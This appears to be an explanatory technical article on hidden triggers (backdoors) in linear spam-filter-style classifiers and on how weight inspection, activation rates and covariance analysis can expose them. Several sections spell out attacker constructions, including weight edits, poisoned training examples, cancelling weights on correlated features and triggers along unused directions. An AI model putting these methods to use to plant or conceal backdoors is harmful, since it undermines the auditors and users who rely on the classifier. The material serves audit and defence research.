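# Why hidden triggers in linear and sparse linear models show up in their weights

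## Linear classifiers, hidden triggers and weight inspection

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes. It takes a fixed list of measurements of each input, multiplies each measurement by a weight, sums the products and compares the total with a threshold. Spam filters and credit scores often work this way, and so does the final layer of most neural networks.

A backdoor is a weakness that someone deliberately puts into a classifier. A secret pattern in the input, called the trigger, makes the classifier assign almost any input to a class the attacker chose, while inputs without the trigger are classified as usual. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the attack for neural networks in *BadNets*, starting with a classifier of handwritten digits, and attributed its stealth to the difficulty of explaining what such a network does. A backdoor is harder to hide in a linear classifier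 because the whole model is one list of numbers, its weights, and anyone who has the list can search it for the values that give the trigger its effect. This search is called weight inspection, and how much it can find depends on what weights a trigger requires to work.

### Features, weights and scores

Each input x has d features. An email filter might have one per word, equal to 1 if the email contains the word and 0 if it does not. Every feature has a weight, positive or negative, and w stands for the full list of weights. The score of an input is

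score(x) = w·x + b,

where w·x is the sum of every feature times its weight and b is a constant. A positive score means one class, a negative score the other. The margin of an input is the distance of its score from the threshold, so with the threshold at zero an input that scores 4.5 has a margin of 4.5. Many papers divide this by the length of w to get a geometric distance, which changes the units and leaves the order of the inputs alone.

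Suppose a company has trained a linear spam filter on 100,000 emails. The filter marks an email as spam if its score is above zero, and almost all spam scores below 6. The vocabulary includes a made-up word, "zindrel", which occurs in 20 of the emails and has weight −6. A spammer whose message scores 4.5 adds "zindrel" under the signature. The score drops to −1.5, and the message reaches the inbox.

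Many linear models report a probability instead of a raw score. They are generalized linear models, which pass the score through a fixed, strictly increasing function to get a prediction. The inverse of that function is called the link. In logistic regression, the most common case, the probability of spam is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so the spammer's word lowers the message's probability from 0.99 to 0.18. Because the function is increasing, the probability exceeds one half exactly when the score exceeds zero. It exceeds 0.9 exactly when the score exceeds ln 9, about 2.2, so a company that wants this stricter cut-off could instead subtract 2.2 from b and keep the cut-off at one half. Once the weights and the cut-off on the score are fixed, the link doesn't affect which inputs a trigger flips. It does affect training, because it helps determine the loss that the weights minimise.

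The word "sparse" has two meanings here. A sparse input has few features present. For example, an email with 200 different words from a vocabulary of 50,000 leaves 49,800 features at zero. A sparse model has few nonzero weights. A spam filter can have sparse inputs and still put some weight on all 50,000 words. A hospital's risk score might be a sparse model whose inputs are not sparse, with five nonzero weights on blood measurements that every patient has. When inputs are sparse, many features appear rarely, while a sparse model leaves fewer weights to inspect.

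### What counts as a trigger, and as a backdoor

A trigger is a change δ that turns an input x into x + δ. For the spam filter, δ is 1 in the position of "zindrel" and 0 everywhere else. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, define triggers for linear classifiers in this additive form and require that the change not alter the true label. Adding an odd word to the bottom of a scam email meets this condition because the email is still a scam. Without the condition, rewriting the scam as an honest letter would also count as an attack.

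The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model puts in the attacker's target class. Researchers normally leave out inputs that already belong to that class, which in the spam example is legitimate mail. The rate there equals the share of spam that scores below 6, which is nearly all of it.

Some triggers work although nobody planted them. Staff at the company may mention the same accounting package in thousands of genuine invoices, and honest training could then give its name a strongly negative weight that any spammer could exploit. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describe such "natural" trojans in neural networks and blame shortcuts in the training data, such as cows that always stand on grass. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring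 Neural Networks is so Easy?*, make the same distinction for a linear classifier. If the trigger points from one class towards the other, it flips the clean model's prediction without any poisoned data, and they do not count that as a backdoor. A backdoor is therefore a difference between the model being audited and the model that honest training would have produced, which the auditor usually does not have.

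*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turns this comparison into a definition that covers any kind of tampering. The backdoored function must disagree with the original on the trigger, but on no more than a small share ε of ordinary inputs. The trigger in this definition is a single input drawn at random. A spammer instead wants a change that works on nearly every message, which is harder to achieve and gives an inspector more to look for.

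### Two ways in

An attacker with write access to the model file can plant a trigger directly by changing a single weight to −6. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies this as model poisoning in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. The attacker can also tamper with the training data, which NIST calls backdoor poisoning. This involves adding the trigger to examples of one class and labelling them as the other class. Training then sets the weights. Manoj and Blum give the example of a spam filter, where the attacker adds a special character to typical spam and labels it "not spam". Reese and colleagues list a third route, tampering with the architecture of a network, for instance through a malicious activation function. A weighted sum offers little opportunity for this unless the attacker alters the code that computes the features.

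Poisoning works because training puts weight where weight reduces the loss. A standard training run picks the w that minimises

average loss over the n examples + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where the second term, the regularisation, charges for large weights at a rate λ. With no mislabelled examples, a nonsense word has little to contribute and the charge keeps its weight near zero. Once a batch of spam containing the word carries the label "not spam", a negative weight on it starts to pay for itself.

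Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) study this objective in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. In their set-up, the attacker picks training examples from one class, shifts each by a chosen distance in a fixed direction and flips its label. The poison fraction is the share of the whole training set altered this way. Seddik and Seddik use almost the same set-up but count the share within the attacked class, so with two classes of equal size their figures are twice as large for the same attack.

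The poisoned fraction of the training set can be tiny. Manoj and Blum consider data in which some features are zero for every clean input, a stronger condition than sparse inputs, and a learner that only minimises its training errors. They prove that a trigger using one of these features can succeed with a number of mislabelled examples that does not grow with the size of the clean set. However, their learner does not penalise large weights, and the attack requires more poisoned examples when λ is above zero.

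NIST reports that around 2016, attackers made several large attempts to corrupt the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter by sending millions of emails, so that other malicious mail would get through later. NIST does not mention a trigger, but the attempts show that outsiders can add data to the training set of a filter that keeps learning from incoming mail.

### Why test accuracy stays normal

Suppose the attacker directly edited the weight for "zindrel", and the word appears in 0.02% of ordinary mail. The edited and original filters agree on every email that lacks the word, so their accuracies can differ by at most 0.02 percentage points. A test set of 10,000 emails would contain about two with the word, and roughly one such test set in seven would contain none. If the filter is 98% accurate, the sampling error on a test set of that size is about 0.14 points, seven times the largest effect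 the edit could have.

Poisoning can change every weight at once, because the model is retrained, but the damage to clean accuracy still tends to be small. For a linear classifier trained by least squares on two bell-shaped clusters of data, Seddik and Seddik calculate that accuracy on clean inputs changes in proportion to the square of the poison fraction. The poison shifts the margins of the two classes by opposite amounts, so to first order the accuracy lost on one class cancels the accuracy gained on the other. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, found a similarly small effect on real images. When they poisoned 1, 10 and 20% of the training data, the loss on clean test images hardly changed for models flexible enough to learn the backdoor. Flynn and colleagues even find that, at a fixed poison fraction, a stronger trigger in the training data raises clean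 accuracy, because the poisoned examples become easier to separate and distort the rest of the fit less.

So a buyer who tests the filter on ordinary mail learns almost nothing about backdoors. However, NIST notes that routine performance figures usually reveal attacks meant to ruin a classifier's overall performance.

### What an auditor may hold

An auditor who can only query the model, known as black-box access, is in the weakest position. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that such access is unreliable for finding failures that ordinary test sets miss, including backdoors. Linear models are a partial exception. If the filter reports its score and the auditor knows the vocabulary, an empty email scores b, an email with a single word scores b plus that word's weight, and d + 1 queries recover the complete model. If the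 filter reports only "spam" or "not spam", recovering the model takes much more work.

An auditor who has only the weights can sort them and look for outliers. Reese and colleagues describe weight analysis as a search for statistical anomalies in the parameters, without running any inputs, and report that it did best on small models. But a list of weights does not show how often each feature occurs. The accounting package may have the same −6 weight as "zindrel", and if the vendor supplies numbered columns instead of words, the auditor cannot see that "zindrel" is an unusual word.

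Clean data fill part of that gap. With a sample of trustworthy mail, the auditor can estimate each feature's activation rate p, the share of clean inputs that contain it, and compare the feature's weight with that rate. The auditor can also use the sample to estimate the clean covariance Σ, a d-by-d table with the variance of each feature on its diagonal and the joint variation of each pair elsewhere. From Σ, the auditor can calculate how much clean inputs vary along any combination of features. A combination along which they hardly vary is called a low-variance direction.

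An auditor is in the strongest position with access to the training set. They can then read the 20 emails that contain "zindrel", and twenty scams labelled "not spam" would be hard to explain away. Few auditors have this access. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI auditing, full access to a model's internals typically covers weights, training procedure and source code but not training data. Casper and colleagues put training data in a separate category, which they call outside-the-box access. The programme that Reese and colleagues describe concentrated on finished models because organisations that take a model from a vendor or a public repository often cannot see its training data.

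The 20 emails containing "zindrel" make up 20/100,000, or 0.0002, of the training set. That fraction is the word's activation rate if all 20 emails are clean, but it is the poison fraction if the attacker wrote them all, in which case the word may never occur in clean mail.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| w, b | weights and constant | "zindrel" has weight −6 |
| δ | the change a trigger makes to an input | 1 for "zindrel", 0 for all other words |
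| p | activation rate of a feature in clean inputs | at most 0.0002 for "zindrel" |
| λ | strength of regularisation | the trainer's choice |
| n | number of training examples | 100,000 |
| d | number of features | the size of the vocabulary |
| Σ | covariance of clean inputs | variance p(1 − p) for each word: about 0.0002 at most for "zindrel", 0.25 for a word in half of all emails |

### The claim

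The case for weight inspection rests on the claim that a backdoor in a linear model must appear as unusual weight on rarely active features. The argument is that some weights in w must change the model's score when the trigger is present, and that clean data must seldom activate the features those weights multiply.

Cinà and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten sevens from ones, directly on the pixels, after poisoning 10% of the training images with a patch three pixels square in the bottom right corner. Handwritten digits almost never reach that corner. Poisoning made the model's weights larger, and they were high exactly where the patch had been. However, 10% is a large share of images to poison, and the experimenters already knew where the trigger was. They also chose a trigger in one fixed spot for these pictures because, as they explain, the influence of a trigger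 covering the whole image is harder to see.

Whether a weight is unusual depends on what it is compared with. A weight of −6 on a word found in 20 emails is suspicious only if training without an attack would not have produced it, which depends on λ and on what the 20 emails contain. NIST cites Khaddaj and colleagues, who argue that without further assumptions about the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a natural feature of the data.

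The claim about rarely active features may need the most correction. Flynn and colleagues proved that, for models trained with squared loss, the trigger direction that does the most damage at a given strength is the one in which the clean data vary least. Simulations with logistic loss gave the same result. In the spam filter, this direction could well be a single rare word. It could also be a weighted combination of common words whose frequencies rise and fall together, if that combination barely changes from email to email. The trigger would then contain no rare features.

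## The basic argument: what a trigger must do to a linear score

The claim about unusual weight on rarely active features rests on four premises.

1. Adding δ to an input changes its score by w·δ, whatever the input is.
2. To flip nearly all inputs of the attacked class, this change must exceed nearly all of their margins.
3. If the trigger changes k features by at most B each and moves the score by M, at least one of their weights has a size of M/(kB) or more.
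4. If those features were often active in clean data, such weights would cost accuracy, or else they would help to classify clean inputs and honest training would have produced them anyway.

A backdoor that leaves accuracy normal therefore needs a large weight on a rare feature. The need for a large weight follows from arithmetic, but the inference that the feature must be rare depends on the data and is weaker.

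### From the score to the weight

The new score is w·(x + δ) + b, which equals (w·x + b) + w·δ. The email's own words affect only the part in brackets, so "zindrel" takes six points off both an advertisement for pills and a fake invoice. A lemma in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) shows that a change flips a correctly classified input if and only if it moves the score towards the other class by more than the input's margin.

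The attack success rate is then the share of spam with a margin below M. A shift of 3, half that of "zindrel", would deliver only spam that scores below 3. Flynn and colleagues also find that success depends on how well the trigger aligns with the weights, which they measure as w·δ for a trigger of length 1.

An attacker who cannot see the model's scores can make the trigger larger than necessary. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned training example can, with high probability, plant a backdoor in a linear classifier. The attacker needs to know the training method, the size of the training set and bounds on the inputs and scores, but none of the individual training examples. The poisoned example points in a random direction and is so long that training has to give it a score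 of at least 1. If clean inputs always score between −20 and 20, adding twenty times the poisoned example to an input raises its score by at least 20, enough to carry any clean input over the threshold.

The bound on the weight comes from adding up the contributions of the k changed features. Each contributes at most B times the size of its weight, so together they move the score by at most kB times the largest of those weights. If they move it by M, the largest weight must be at least M/(kB). The average size of the k weights must also be at least M/(kB), which is a slightly stronger bound. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of a linear Android malware detector, contains the same inequality in another form. When K features are modified, the change in score per modified feature cannot exceed the average of the K largest weights.

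In the spam filter, a word is either absent or present, so B is 1. A one-word trigger that lowers the score by 6 needs a weight of −6. If the trigger has three words, at least one must have a weight of −2 or lower. All three might have weights of −2, or one might have a weight of −5 and the others −0.5 each.

The limit B matters as much as the number of features. If the filter counted how often each word occurs, a spammer could write a word with weight −0.1 sixty times and get the same six points. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) tests a detector of malicious PDF files whose features are keyword counts. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF, so the simulated attacks cap each count at its highest value in the training data. Without a cap, any negative weight is enough for a trigger, and the bound on the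 weight falls to zero. The one-example attack of Peinemann and colleagues exploits the lack of a cap. A poisoned example of length r scores 1 if the model has a weight of only 1/r along its direction, and the attacker makes up for the small weight with a very long trigger. An auditor therefore has to know what values each feature can take in practice.

### Why the feature should be rare

Suppose an attacker with write access picks a word that occurs in a tenth of all spam and sets its weight to −6. The filter now delivers nearly all the spam that contains the word, and an ordinary accuracy test reveals the loss. To avoid this, the attacker needs a word that hardly ever occurs in unmodified spam.

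A word's frequency in legitimate mail does not limit its weight in the same way. A word that occurs in a tenth of legitimate emails and in no spam can have any negative weight without harming accuracy, because the weight only pushes legitimate mail further to the correct side. Training without an attack would already have given this word a negative weight, perhaps −1, and the attacker can lower it to −6 without reducing accuracy. The usual form of the claim is therefore too strong, because the feature has to be rare only in the class whose inputs the attacker wants to flip. An auditor who calculates one activation rate for all mail could miss this word, so it is better to calculate p separately for spam and legitimate mail.

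Features that clean inputs never use give the attacker the most freedom. Peinemann and colleagues prove that if clean inputs have no component along the poisoned direction, the poisoned linear model gives the same predictions on them as the clean model. Manoj and Blum measure this freedom by "memorization capacity", which is roughly the number of unusual inputs whose labels a learner could set at will without changing the label of any clean input. If the model has d features and the clean data occupy only s dimensions, the capacity for additive triggers is at least d − s. In another of their examples, the clean data fill out a convex region and the capacity is zero. A backdoor there has to change the labels of some clean inputs, though these could be only the spam emails that happen to contain "zindrel".

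*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) reaches a compatible result from the attacker's side. For a trigger of fixed length, the best direction is the one in which the density of clean data falls off most, and if the clean data occupy only a subspace, the trigger can be arbitrarily short. In a linear model, however, a shorter trigger needs proportionally larger weights, so making it ten times shorter to hide it in the input requires weights ten times larger.

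### Triggers whose effect varies between inputs

Even the plain spam filter does not quite satisfy the first premise. Adding a word to an email that already contains it changes nothing, because the feature is already 1. This hardly matters for a rare word, but a trigger made of common words loses part of its effect on many emails.

Interaction features cause a larger departure. Suppose the filter also has a feature for every pair of words, equal to 1 if the email contains both. Adding "zindrel" to an email of 200 words now switches on 200 pair features as well as the feature for the word itself. If each of those pairs has a weight of −0.03 and the word alone has none, the score drops by 6. In an email of 50 words, it drops by only 1.5. The bound still holds for each email if k counts the features that change rather than the words the spammer typed. With k at about 200, it requires at least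 one weight with a magnitude of only about 0.03. These pairs are at least as rare as "zindrel", so one can still search for weight on rare features, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion pairs to search. An attacker could also use fewer pairs with larger weights, for instance by pairing "zindrel" with words such as "the" that nearly every email contains.

Many text classifiers divide each email's feature vector by the vector's length, so that long emails do not score higher just for having more words. With b = −1, a 200-word email whose weights add up to 55 scores 55/√200 − 1, or about 2.9. Adding "zindrel" at weight −6 lowers the score by only about 0.4, and getting the email delivered by adding that one word would take a weight of about −41. A nine-word email with the same original score would need a weight of only about −8.5.

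Normalisation also permits a trigger whose added words have zero weight. If the spammer pads the 200-word email with 2,826 such words, the score falls just below zero, because the padding shrinks the contribution of the original words and leaves b unchanged. The weights responsible are the ordinary ones that made the email look like spam. This cannot happen if b is zero, because dividing a sum by a positive number does not change its sign. In that case, the four premises apply to the sum before the division.

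A trigger might also delete words. Deleting a word has an effect only if the email contained it, so a deletion trigger that works for nearly all spam must remove something that nearly all spam contains. Suppose almost every email includes a header line naming the program that sent it. An attacker adds 6 to the weight of this feature and subtracts 6 from b. Emails with the line keep the same score, but a spammer who removes it gets a score 6 points lower than before the attacker's change. This feature's activation rate p is near 1 and that of "zindrel" is near 0, so both have a variance p(1 − p) close to zero. An auditor can handle the deletion trigger by replacing the feature with one that is active when the line is missing, which is rare.

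Deletion is harder to analyse when the words are only fairly common. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained classifiers to withstand the loss of any K features. The worst K features to delete from an input are those that contribute most to its margin, and these differ between inputs. When the same K features had to be deleted from every input, Globerson and Roweis could find the worst set only by trying every combination, which was often impractical because K needed to be around 10.

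### Small margins and ordinary words

A spammer may want to deliver only one message. If that message scores 0.3, a word with weight −0.4 is enough, and a filter could have hundreds of words like that. The bound on the weight still holds, but with M at 0.3 it doesn't help an inspector find the trigger. The word would fail on any spam that scores above 0.4, so it is not a trigger that works on nearly all spam. However, a spammer who can rewrite the message can lower its score first and then use a weaker trigger.

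Ordinary words can also add up to a trigger that works on a large share of spam. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on about half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was naive Bayes, which sets each word's weight from how often the word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, and the other was a form of logistic regression. They rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam scored 1 above the threshold. Adding any list of words whose weights sum to −1 would then get half of the blocked spam past the filter.

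The most negative single weights were −0.13 for naive Bayes and −0.63 for logistic regression, so by the bound an attacker must add at least eight words for naive Bayes and at least two for logistic regression. An attacker who used tens of thousands of test messages to find out which dictionary words lowered the score needed 29 and 9 words, whose average weights were therefore about −0.03 and −0.11. An attacker who sent no test messages, and used only public collections of text to guess which words were typical of legitimate mail, needed 112 and 149.

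Nobody had planted these weights. The words worked because they were more common in legitimate mail than in spam, so their weights helped the filters classify ordinary mail, which the fourth premise allows for. Such words are natural triggers, and a search for large weights on rare features is not designed to find them. They may be easier to remove than to find. When Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on spam that contained the added words, the filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack.

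### Computing the strongest trigger

The M/(kB) bound gives a minimum weight for a given trigger. An auditor can also work in reverse, using the weights to calculate the strongest trigger of any given size, without knowing whether anyone planted one.

The calculation needs a measure of the trigger's size, written ‖δ‖, and a limit ε on it. Each such measure, or norm, has a dual norm, written ‖w‖\*, which is the largest value that w·u can take for any change u of size 1 or less. The strongest trigger within the limit moves the score by exactly

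ε‖w‖\*.

*Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) uses this result to train linear models that withstand small changes to their inputs. In principle, this training requires finding the most harmful change to every training example at every step, but in a linear model one can skip the search and subtract ε‖w‖\* from each example's margin. The amount is the same for every example because a change's effect on the score does not depend on the input it is added to.

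The dual norm takes a different form for each kind of limit:

| Limit on the trigger | Largest possible change in score | How to achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| each feature changes by at most ε | ε times the sum of the sizes of all weights | change every feature by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight |
| the changes add up to at most ε | ε times the size of the largest weight | spend the whole change on that feature |
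| the trigger's geometric length is at most ε | ε times the length of w | change each feature in proportion to its weight |
| at most k features change, by at most 1 each | the sum of the k largest weight sizes | change those k features by 1 |

The last row follows from a general result on norms in *Fitting Spectral Decay with the k-Support Norm* (2016). That row applies when the attacker can move features in either direction. A spammer who can only add words benefits only from negative weights, so the strongest trigger is the k words with the most negative weights. A computer can find them by sorting the weights, which takes a fraction of a second for 50,000 weights.

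Suppose that without "zindrel" the most negative weights in the filter are −1.1, −1.0, −0.9 and so on in steps of 0.1. The best single word then moves the score by 1.1 and the best three words move it by 3.0. Moving it by 6 takes eight words. With "zindrel" in the vocabulary, the best single word moves the score by 6 and the best three move it by 8.1. The auditor can convert these figures into attack success rates by counting how many emails in a sample of spam have smaller margins.

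An attacker with a particular input in mind can do slightly better by also removing features. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* gives an exact procedure for features that are either 0 or 1. It goes through the weights from largest to smallest absolute value, removes a feature if it is present and counts towards malware, adds it if it is absent and counts against, and stops when it reaches the permitted number of changes. Against the standard detector, two changes per app cut the share of malware caught to 60%, at a false alarm rate of 1%. The researchers then trained a version with a cap on every weight. Its largest weight averaged 0.5, compared with 2.5 in the standard detector, and it took fifteen changes to lower detection by the same amount. Stronger regularisation had a similar but smaller effect on the logistic regression filter that Lowd and Meek attacked, and the attacker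 needed 60% to 100% more words.

Demontis and colleagues use the dual norm to explain why a cap helps. If attackers are limited in the total amount of change they can make, the most they can shift the score depends on the largest weight, so training should penalise that weight. In tests on spam and PDF malware, a classifier trained with this penalty resisted attack best of the five they compared. But the penalty works against sparsity, because it spreads the weight over many features. Concentrating the weight in a few features makes a model easier to read and also makes its decisions easier to flip with a small number of changes.

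A cap on each weight gives much less protection if the attacker can change every feature slightly. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) derives the strongest attack of this kind, which moves each feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. In a classifier for 784-pixel images with an average weight size of 0.05, changing every pixel by 0.1 can move the score by 0.1 × 784 × 0.05, or about 3.9, although the average pixel contributes only 0.005. With k this large, the bound no longer implies a conspicuous weight, but the auditor can still calculate the shift exactly.

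No such shortcut exists for neural networks in general. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer questions about different kinds of model whose inputs are all 0 or 1. Finding the smallest number of features that must change to flip a given decision takes polynomial time for a linear classifier. For networks of ReLU units, a standard type of artificial neuron, the same problem is NP-complete, so there is almost certainly no efficient method that works on every network. Counting how many of all possible inputs fall in a given class when some features are fixed is intractable for both kinds of model. This makes a trigger's exact success rate over every possible email impractical to compute, but an auditor cares about real spam, and a sample is enough to estimate the rate there.

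An auditor can therefore work out what a trigger would do to a linear model's score, as long as they know the features and how an attacker can change them. If the vendor supplies only numbered columns, the auditor can tell that one column takes six points off every score, but not which word a spammer would have to type. If the features include pairs of words, adding one word changes many features at once, so sorting the weights no longer gives the best trigger.

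Even when both conditions are met, the calculation can't show whether a weight was planted or learned from clean data, because a weight of −6 moves the score by the same amount either way.

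## From rare features to rare combinations of features

The fourth premise applies to individual features. It assumes that a large weight on a common feature will affect the scores of clean inputs. This fails when two features rise and fall together and their weights cancel.

Suppose the spam filter also counts the words and the letters in each email and rescales both counts to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Long emails have more of both, so the correlation between the counts is 0.99. An attacker with write access adds a weight of −5 on the word count and +5 on the letter count. Neither feature is rare, since every email has words and letters. On ordinary mail the two contributions nearly cancel, and their sum has a variance of

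25 + 25 − 2 × 25 × 0.99 = 0.5,

or a standard deviation of about 0.7. Most scores therefore move by less than a point, and only emails that were already close to the threshold are likely to change class.

A spammer now puts spaces inside words, as in "i n v o i c e", until the word count rises by 2. The letter count doesn't change. The score drops by 10, which is enough for nearly all spam to be delivered.

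The trigger produces a word count that is unusually high for the number of letters. In ordinary mail, the difference between the two counts has a variance of only 0.02, or a standard deviation of about 0.14. The trigger raises that difference by 2, or about 14 standard deviations, but it raises the word count by only two standard deviations. Many long emails have word counts that high, so an auditor who looks for weight on rarely active features finds nothing wrong.

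The weight of +5 contributes nothing to the trigger's effect, because the trigger doesn't change the letter count. The +5 serves only to hide the −5, which would otherwise add a standard deviation of 5 to clean scores and noticeably reduce the filter's accuracy.

Honest training can also produce large opposite weights on correlated features, so such weights do not prove tampering. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, showed that weights fitted by least squares are likely to be unsatisfactory when the features are not orthogonal (roughly, when they are correlated). According to the University of Virginia Library's *Addressing Multicollinearity*, a feature's weight can even be negative when, by common sense, it should be positive. The remedy Hoerl and Kennard proposed has the same effect as the penalty λ on large weights.

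### The covariance inequality

The corrected claim has to specify how rare a combination of features must be. The clean covariance Σ contains the information needed for this, because the variance of w·x over clean inputs is wᵀΣw. For the two counts, this formula gives the 0.5 calculated above.

The derivation rewrites the effect of the trigger as

w·δ = (Σ^½w)·(Σ^−½δ),

where Σ^½ is the matrix that gives Σ when multiplied by itself and Σ^−½ is its inverse. The two matrices cancel, so the value is unchanged. Multiplying inputs by Σ^−½ is called whitening. It rescales the data so that clean inputs vary equally in every direction, and defenders also use it to test training data for poison. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two lists of numbers, w·δ for example, is never larger than the length of one times the length of the other. Squaring both sides gives

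(w·δ)² ≤ (wᵀΣw)(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

The left side is the trigger's squared effect on the score. On the right, wᵀΣw is the variance of clean scores, and δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is the squared size of the trigger, measured in standard deviations of the clean data. That size is the largest number of standard deviations by which the trigger shifts any linear combination of features. The score is one such combination, so the trigger cannot shift it further than that.

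For the two counts, δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is 4/(1 − 0.99²), or about 201, so the trigger's size is about 14.2. The left side of the inequality is exactly 100 and the right side is about 100.5, so the attacker's weights are almost as effective as the inequality allows.

Applied to all the weights of a working filter, however, the inequality demands little. If spam scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, a trigger that shifts them by 6 needs a size of only 4. The ordinary weights already spread the scores, and a trigger can exploit that spread without any backdoor. To describe a backdoor, one has to apply the inequality to the difference between the tampered weights and the weights that honest training would have produced. Let M now be the shift that this difference adds when the trigger is present, and let τ be the standard deviation of the changes it makes to clean scores. Then the trigger's size must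 be at least

M/τ clean standard deviations.

This replaces the fourth premise. A backdoor can affect triggered inputs strongly and clean inputs weakly only if the trigger changes some combination of features by more than that combination usually varies on clean inputs. The features in the combination may all be common. A constant shift in clean scores does not count towards τ, because the attacker can cancel it by changing b. As with activation rates, the auditor should estimate Σ from spam alone.

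A trigger's size in standard deviations also limits how often clean inputs can look like triggered ones. For any distribution, at most 1/t² of clean inputs lie t or more standard deviations from the average along a given combination of features. For the spaced-out words, at 14.2 standard deviations, the limit is 0.5%. If the data are bell-shaped, the share is far smaller.

The two sides of the inequality are equal when the weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹δ. Seddik and Seddik use this condition to find the direction in which a neural network would best detect a given trigger. An attacker can also use it to choose the weights that disturb clean scores least. For the trigger that raises only the word count, those weights are −5 on words and +4.95 on letters.

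### Independent words and words that occur together

If the features are independent, Σ has only variances in it, and the trigger's squared size is the sum of each squared change divided by that feature's variance. Adding one word with activation rate p then has a size of

1/√(p(1 − p)).

Adding "zindrel", which has a rate of 0.0002, shifts an email's score by about 71 times the standard deviation of the word's contribution to clean scores. This ratio is 3.3 for a word in a tenth of all emails and 2 for a word in half of them. If an attacker wants a single word to shift the score by 6, the standard deviation of its contribution to clean scores is 0.085 for "zindrel" and 3 for the word in half of all emails. The original claim about rare features is therefore correct for one-word triggers when words are independent. A trigger made of independent words that each occur in a tenth of all emails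 would need about 450 words to match the ratio for "zindrel".

Words in real emails are not independent. Suppose "Hong" and "Kong" each occur in 5% of emails, and only 0.02% of emails contain one without the other, split evenly between the two. An attacker adds a weight of +6 to "Hong" and −6 to "Kong". Emails with both words or neither keep their scores. A spammer who writes "Kong" alone lowers the score by 6. The size of this trigger is about 71 standard deviations, the same as for "zindrel", even though each word is 250 times as common as "zindrel".

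An auditor can correct for this with a diagnostic called the variance inflation factor. As the University of Virginia Library explains, it measures how much a feature's correlation with other features increases the uncertainty of its fitted weight. The factor equals 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the feature's variance that the other features can predict. Analysts usually treat 10 or more as a sign of too much correlation, although some use a limit of 3 or even 2. The factor is about 50 for each of the two counts and about 240 for "Kong".

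Dividing a feature's variance by its inflation factor gives the variance that the other features cannot predict. For "Kong" this is 0.0475/240, or about 0.0002, which matches the variance of "zindrel". So for a trigger that changes only one feature, the auditor should ask how often that feature differs from the value predicted from the rest of the email. For triggers that change several features, the auditor still needs the full matrix.

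### Directions that clean data never use

Some combinations of features do not vary in clean data. The simplest example is a word that never occurs, but common features can form such a combination too. Suppose a filter counts capital letters, small letters and all letters, and the company's mail is entirely in English. The last count is always the sum of the other two. If an attacker adds +6 to the weights for capitals and small letters and −6 to the weight for all letters, the scores of ordinary emails stay the same. Arabic letters have no capital or small forms, so if the filter includes them in its count of all letters, a spammer can lower an email's score by 6 by adding one.

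Σ has no inverse in this case, and the trigger is infinitely large when measured in clean standard deviations. The inequality then no longer forces the attacker to disturb clean scores. Accuracy tests on clean mail cannot detect the change, however many emails they include.

A direction along which clean data never vary is dangerous only if an attacker can move an input along it. If the general count recognised only the letters A to Z, it would equal the sum of the other two counts for every possible email. No trigger could then exploit the weights, even though they would look just as strange.

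A sample of clean mail can also make used directions look unused. With 10,000 emails and 50,000 words, the estimated covariance has no variance in at least 40,001 directions, because there are fewer emails than words. A common solution is to add a small constant to every variance before inverting the matrix, which keeps the trigger sizes finite. Seddik and Seddik add 0.0001 in their experiments on images. The constant then determines how large a trigger in an apparently unused direction appears, so the auditor should not rely much on the exact size.

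### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum define memorization capacity using k non-overlapping groups of inputs, each assigned to one of the two classes. A learner can memorize the groups if, for every possible assignment, it has a classifier that gives each group its assigned class and still labels clean inputs correctly with probability 1. The memorization capacity is the largest number of groups the learner can memorize. In a backdoor attack, a group consists of all the inputs that a trigger can produce from the attacked class.

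Manoj and Blum prove that a poisoning attack exists if the capacity for such groups is at least 1. A capacity of k allows k different triggers at once, each with its own target class. Manoj and Blum also prove that no attack can meet their definition of success if the capacity is zero. If triggered inputs occur with positive probability in clean data, misclassifying them lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount, which the definition does not allow. If they have probability zero, a successful attack shows that the learner could give them either label without affecting clean inputs, so the capacity is at least 1.

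A linear classifier whose clean data fill only s of the d dimensions has a capacity of at least d − s because of the unused directions. In the proof, an attacker picks a direction perpendicular to all clean data and puts enough weight on it for the trigger to move the score by twice the largest clean score. Clean inputs have no component in that direction, so their scores stay the same. There are d − s such perpendicular directions, each with room for one trigger. If the mail of a company with a vocabulary of 50,000 words filled only 45,000 dimensions, an attacker could plant 5,000 triggers. The capacity of a linear classifier with no constant term is at most d.

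The attacker does not even need to know which directions are unused. Manoj and Blum prove that a random direction works with high probability if d is at least of the order of

s·log(s/q)/γ²,

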